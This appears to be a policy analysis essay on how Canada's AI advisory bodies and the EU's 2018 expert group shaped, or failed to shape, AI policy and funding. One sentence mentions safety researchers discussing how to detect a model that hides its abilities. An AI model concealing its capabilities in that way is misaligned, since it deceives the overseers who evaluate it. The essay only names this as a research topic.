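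A focus on growth doesn't explain the digital regulator as easily, since the regulator can fine technology companies 3 per cent of their global revenue. But the strategy gives a reason for creating it, which is that people won't use AI until they trust it. A government that believed this would spend more readily on protections that ordinary users notice, such as privacy and safer chatbots, than on tests for rare disasters. Ottawa's funding promises roughly fit this explanation, with $176.3 million for the regulator and $50 million for the safety institute.

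If AI safety advocates have gained direct access to the prime minister, Ottawa's decisions should eventually reflect it. The government might require developers to test their models, give the institute's head a seat on the council, or support the red lines Bengio wants. As far as the public record shows, it had done none of these by early December. Its funding for LawZero isn't evidence of that access, because it promised the money before Carney named the council.

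But two months is too short for a fair test. Suppose someone thought on October 2 that the growth and safety readings were equally likely. The chance of seeing no new rule for advanced AI by December might have been 95 per cent without safety access and still 80 per cent with it, because laws take time. Seeing no rule should then raise that person's confidence in the growth reading only from 50 to about 54 per cent. By the end of 2027, the two chances might be 80 and 30 per cent, and seeing no rule would raise that confidence from 50 to about 73 per cent. These numbers are guesses, but any sensible ones would show that the later date is a much better test.

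Some benefits of access would also be invisible to the public, since the government would have nothing to announce if Bengio talked Carney out of a reckless decision.

If the coordination reading is right, Carney should take a close interest in the council, and it should work on problems that no department can solve alone. His office has promised that he will take such an interest. The 500-megawatt pledge is a good example of such a problem because it involves public finance, electricity and industrial policy, but nothing shows that the council has discussed it.

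This reading explains the choice of Pitfield, Thomas and Pichette better than that of the other ten members, most of whom have never run a government department. A prime minister who mainly wanted coordination could have formed a committee of the senior public servants who control the budgets. Ottawa has also kept its separate AI advisory groups for labour and culture, which gives it more advice to coordinate.

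## Whether earlier advisory bodies' members shaped policy

Two months of decisions are too few to show how the National Council's membership will affect policy, but Ottawa and the European Commission have both appointed AI advisers before. Those advisers' names, much of their advice and the policies that followed are public. If the names alone would have been enough to predict the policies, the 13 names Carney announced in October would be worth studying closely.

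### The 2019 council's first task

The Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence began in May 2019 with several members a safety campaigner might have picked. Bengio was a co-chair, and Ottawa Business Journal's *MindBridge CEO Fathi, University of Ottawa profs join feds' AI advisory council* also lists Hinton and two law professors, Ian Kerr and Teresa Scassa. The business members included Eli Fathi, who ran an audit software company, and the other co-chair, Foteini Agrafioti, who was chief science officer at the Royal Bank of Canada.

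Their first major project was a working group on commercialising Canadian-owned AI, which officials had announced in the council's launch release (reposted by TMCnet, 2019). The group finished in February 2020. *Commercialization Working Group Final Report February 2020* (Government of Canada, 2020) warned that Canada had only a short time to profit from its lead in research and talent. It made recommendations on skilled workers, regulation, incentives for companies to use AI, publicity for success stories, and computing power. All five topics appear again in AI for All six years later, which suggests either that the advice was good or that nobody had managed to carry it out.

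Funding for commercialisation followed the council's advice. The first national AI strategy, in 2017, put its $125 million into science. *Debow, Pichette and Pineau are among the tech leaders who will help* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that when the Liberals renewed the strategy in April 2021 with $443.8 million, they set aside $185 million, or 42 per cent, for programmes to help commercialise AI. The Government of Canada's *Annual report 2020–21* gave the council some of the credit, calling its advice "critical in realizing this next phase of AI investment."

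That is the clearest official claim of influence for any of these Canadian bodies, but officials were praising a council the government had appointed, for advice it had requested before the members met. The government would presumably have given the same task to a council with no famous scientists. The members probably helped fill in a plan more than they changed a minister's mind.

### Advice on safety and on the failed AI law

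On September 22, 2023, officials asked members about a draft voluntary code of conduct for companies that make or run generative AI. According to ISED's summary of the meeting, members suggested, among other changes, that the code cover organisations as well as "firms". The government launched the code five days later, and the text still referred to firms.

On larger questions, the record is mixed. In April 2023, members wanted faster regulation and discussed campaigning publicly for the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which never became law. That November, they called for more AI safety research, better testing of models and sovereign computing power. Five months later, the federal budget funded a safety institute and computing. The council may have influenced those decisions, but Britain and the United States had both announced safety institutes at the start of November 2023, and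 Ottawa could easily have copied its allies without the council's advice.

The summaries don't name speakers, so outsiders can't tell what Bengio argued for. Despite his fame, not everyone agreed with him. At the April meeting, someone complained that the recent open letter on AI made the technology sound inherently bad. This was presumably the letter from March in which Bengio and Pisano called for a pause.

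### Separating safety from growth

In March 2025 the government recast the council with more people from business, including executives from Cohere, the Edmonton AI developer AltaML and the retailer Canadian Tire. The new co-chairs, Diane Gutiw and Olivier Blais, came from the consulting firms CGI and Moov AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025). Five of the 11 members on Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's current list work for companies. The list also includes Bengio and Pisano, but neither of the law professors from 2019.

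A separate body, the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, advises on the risks of AI. Bengio chairs it, and its nine other members include Joëlle Pineau, who then led AI research at Meta and later joined Cohere, and David Duvenaud, who had led a team at Anthropic that tested its models for dangerous behaviour.

Members of the two bodies started with very different worries. In *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies* (Hemmadi, 2025), AltaML's co-chief executive, Nicole Janssen, said that Canada was missing a massive opportunity and that pressure to move quickly would probably come from the industry members. She hoped the safety group would show how to deal with risks and not stoke new fears. Duvenaud, who sat on the other body, said that no one had a good plan for a world in which machines match and then exceed human abilities.

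The only evidence of how the change affected the main council is a summary of one meeting, in June 2025. Members discussed reusing open-source tools in government, removing procurement barriers, and promoting Canadian AI companies through the G7. At the last meeting before the change, they had discussed how regulation could encourage companies to show that their systems were safe, but the June summary contains nothing similar. Officials had chosen both topics for the June meeting, though, so its narrower range may have had little to do with who attended.

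The safety group's work is even harder to follow. ISED expects it to meet every six to eight weeks, which would have meant roughly 12 to 16 meetings by December 2026, but no summaries or reports have appeared. The department must approve any report before publication. The group's written rules require members to avoid even apparent conflicts of interest, and the minutes are supposed to record when someone withdraws from a discussion.

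Separate groups let researchers discuss how to detect a model that hides its abilities without first explaining the problem to members from outside the field, such as retailers. But somebody else then has to connect the two groups' advice. If the main council recommended putting AI agents into every federal department and the safety group thought agents weren't ready, a minister could get both memos without either group having responded to the other. Bengio and Elissa Strome, who oversees the national research programme at CIFAR, belong to both bodies and could point out the conflict if they noticed it.

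Bengio and Hadfield sit on the National Council with Jacobs and Vachon, so they can object while the council is still writing a recommendation. They may also have to compromise on the wording.

### The task force's 28 members and 30 days

Evan Solomon planned an AI Strategy Task Force of 20 people in September 2025, named 26 two days later, and ended up with 28. The last two added were Doyin Adeyemi, a law and business student, and Sarah Ryan, a researcher at the public employees' union CUPE. About half of the final members came from companies, investment firms or business groups. The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy Taskforce* sorts the members into eight themes, with four people, or 14 per cent, under safe AI and public trust. Safety and governance specialists make up almost exactly the same share of the National Council. One of the four was Pineau, by then Cohere's chief AI officer.

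Solomon gave the task force's members 30 days to consult their networks and write recommendations. A startup founder would presumably have consulted many other founders. The public had October to respond, and more than 11,000 people took part. Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the task force's reports didn't appear until early February because the schedule was unrealistic, yet the public got no extension. She argues that short deadlines favour people with time and resources.

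The members produced 32 reports, with some sending more than one. A reporter read all 348 pages for BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force* and found broad agreement that Canada was strong in research but weak in commercialisation and short of computing power. The members' proposed remedies conflicted. On regulation, Daniel Debow of the advocacy group Build Canada wanted no new AI rules if possible. According to Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada’s AI task force is split on how to deal with the tech’s risks*, Pineau preferred to work through existing laws, while Adeyemi wanted outright bans and a new regulator. The advice varied so much that almost any policy Ottawa chose would have matched some member's recommendation.

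### Which recommendations reached AI for All

Solomon told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that the task force's advice had helped shape the strategy (House of Commons of Canada, 2026). The table compares ten recommendations with the strategy he published in June.

| Member | Recommendation | What AI for All contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajay Agrawal | Five national "moonshots", each with a measurable goal | AI Missions Program, starting with health care, with no numerical goal yet | Partly adopted |
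| Patrick Pichette | World's cheapest safe data centres, for countries that want control of their data | Large data centres, mainly for Canadian clients | Partly adopted |
| Patrick Pichette | Make big pension funds invest in Canadian technology | No such requirement | Absent |
| Sam Ramadori (LawZero) | Coalition of middle powers that share computing | Sovereign Technology Alliance, begun with Germany | Partly adopted |
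| Olivier Blais | Trust label for AI products | Canada Trusted AI Certification | Adopted |
| Joëlle Pineau | Support for open-source AI | International effort and a shared library of tools | Adopted |
| Taylor Owen (McGill University) | Use online safety and privacy laws to regulate AI | Promises of both laws | Adopted |
| Mary Wells (University of Waterloo) | Red lines, and an independent monitor of government AI | Neither | Absent |
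| Doyin Adeyemi | List of prohibited uses | None | Absent |
| Shelly Bruce (former head of Canada's cyber agency) | Compulsory security standards and incident reports for developers | Voluntary work with leading companies | Absent |

AI for All adopted less of Agrawal's proposal than the word "missions" suggests. One of his moonshots would cut the time between a patient's referral and treatment tenfold, for example from 30 weeks to three. He thinks private companies won't take on such a project because the benefits go to society and not to their shareholders. He also thinks the goal has to come first, and wrote in *Canada Needs an AI ‘Moonshot’* that an AI strategy should be judged by whether it measurably improves Canadians' lives, "not by how widely AI is deployed". AI for All has a firm target for how widely businesses adopt AI but only a general promise of shorter hospital waits.

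Agrawal may not even have been the source of the missions. Cari Covent, a former Canadian Tire executive, proposed programmes called "AI Mission Canada" and gave shorter hospital waits as an example. The name and first subject of the government's programme are at least as close to her version as to his. Agrawal is on the National Council and Covent isn't, so tracing the idea only through the council's members would probably give him too much credit.

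Pichette's data centre plan was much more ambitious than the government's. *Ottawa must help speed up data centre build-out, AI advisors say* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that he wanted Canada to sell computing to other countries and increase annual electricity generation by as much as 250 terawatt-hours over seven years, roughly two-fifths of what the country generates now. Both Pichette and AI for All promote Canada's cold climate, which makes cooling cheaper, but AI for All has no price target.

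The government did not adopt Pichette's pension proposal. He wanted the eight largest funds eventually to put 5 per cent of their assets into national technology priorities, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa advised to choose champions and spend big to build AI industry*. CPP Investments' share would be about $36 billion, which would be hard to reconcile with the fund's legal duty to seek the best return. Pichette now sits on the National Council with John Graham, who runs that fund and would be an informed opponent if the idea came up again.

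The safety members had the most success where the government already had plans. Owen wanted online harms law to cover AI platforms, a digital safety commission to investigate them, and a stronger privacy bill. He argued in his *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* that targeted changes like these could work without a separate AI law. Ottawa announced such a commission within weeks of the strategy. But Owen had advised the Liberals on online harms years earlier, and the last Parliament had already considered bills on online harms and privacy.

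The requests that failed would have banned some uses of AI or imposed new duties on the companies that develop it. Opposition from industry members could explain why they failed, but so could the government's experience with its last AI bill. Debow's advice not to revive that bill matches the policy, but before the task force had written anything, Solomon had already said he wouldn't revive it wholesale, so the advice can't have caused the policy.

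### Choosing advisers who already agree

Members' views can also match policy because a minister appoints people whose views he likes. Ian Rae, who runs a company that manages computing infrastructure, explained his ideas about sovereignty at a September 2025 roundtable attended by Carney and Solomon. The Logic describes his seat on the task force as the reward. *Tech adoption ‘moves at the speed of trust,’ Dean Wells says* (Pender, 2025) reports that Wells joined after Solomon had taken an interest in her work on public trust. In such cases, the policy may affect who is appointed more than the appointees affect the policy.

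Only two of the 28 task force members, Agrawal and Pichette, joined the National Council. Both had worked on the theme of scaling up Canadian champions and attracting investment, and none of the four safety members joined them. This is limited evidence of the government's priorities, because two members chosen at random would share a theme about one time in ten, and Carney filled the safety seats with Bengio and Hadfield, who are better known in the field than any of the four.

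### The European group that lost its red lines

Wells and Adeyemi wanted limits like those in the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain uses. A group of EU advisers had struggled to agree on such limits five years before the Act became law.

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. Many worked for companies. The *Innovation & Commercialization Working Group Report* of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body, notes that one of these was Jean-François Gagné, who ran the Montreal startup Element AI. The group also included academics and people from a consumer organisation, a trade union confederation and a digital rights group.

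Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, had the job of drafting its red lines with Urs Bergmann, a machine learning researcher at the online retailer Zalando. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. Metzinger described the group's response in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an article he published in April 2019 as the group released its ethics guidelines. The chair, a former president of Nokia, gently asked whether they could remove the phrase "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives then insisted on dropping the term "red lines". The guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead.

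Metzinger counted four ethicists among the 52 members. He accused industry of using ethical debate to delay binding laws, though he also thought the guidelines were the best in the world at the time.

Another philosopher in the group, Luciano Floridi, defended the guidelines in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as a benchmark for judging whether an AI system is ethically acceptable. The group said the guidelines were never meant to replace legislation. In June 2019, it used its second document, on policy and investment, to recommend a legal ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals, a version of a red line that the same 52 members had softened in April.

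The headcount is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the 48 members who weren't ethicists included consumer and rights advocates with good reason to want firm limits, and Bergmann, who helped write the red lines, worked for a company. Outsiders can check only part of Metzinger's account. The first public draft, from December 2018, already used the term "critical concerns", so any argument over the earlier wording took place in private. His account is believable, but he was on one side of the argument.

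The AI Act later restored some of what Metzinger had lost. The Commission proposed four prohibitions in 2021, and after negotiations with the European Parliament and member states, the law adopted in 2024 had eight. They cover one of the three red lines he described, social scoring, by companies as well as governments. They also cover some forms of manipulation, facial recognition and emotion recognition. His second red line, lethal weapons, remains outside the Act because it exempts military systems. The Act doesn't ban the third, uncontrollable AI, but it makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks.

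The group's makeup may well explain the soft wording of the April 2019 text, but it explains little about the law that followed. Elected politicians shaped that law over several years, under pressure from many people who had never been members of the group.

### What the names could have told a forecaster

The membership lists alone could have misled a reader about later policy in both Canada and Europe. Canada funded commercialisation first, although the presence of Bengio and Hinton on its 2019 list might have suggested a push for AI safety. The European law included prohibitions, which a reader of the European list might have expected industry to keep out.

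In Canada, the instructions given to advisory bodies were a better guide to their advice than their membership was. Before the 2019 council met, officials had told it to work on commercialisation, and only one of the task force's eight themes covered safe AI and public trust. This suggests that the National Council will mostly give advice on adoption, national champions and infrastructure, regardless of what Bengio says in the meetings. But the government both writes the instructions and picks the members, so their effects are hard to separate.

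The choice of members may still matter. Nobody knows what the task force would have recommended with 14 safety researchers and four executives, or whether Solomon would have listened. Private advice may also have stopped bad ideas that the public never heard about. The precedents show only that a list of members alone has been a weak basis for predicting laws and budgets.

Under a stricter test, advice would count as influential only if it was unusual, came before the government had taken a position, and later appeared in policy in recognisable detail. Debow's advice on the AI law came too late, and Agrawal's moonshots lost their numerical goals. Blais's trust label probably comes closest to passing, although other countries have tried similar labels. It was cheap, required nothing of companies, and fit Solomon's existing line that adoption "moves at the speed of trust."
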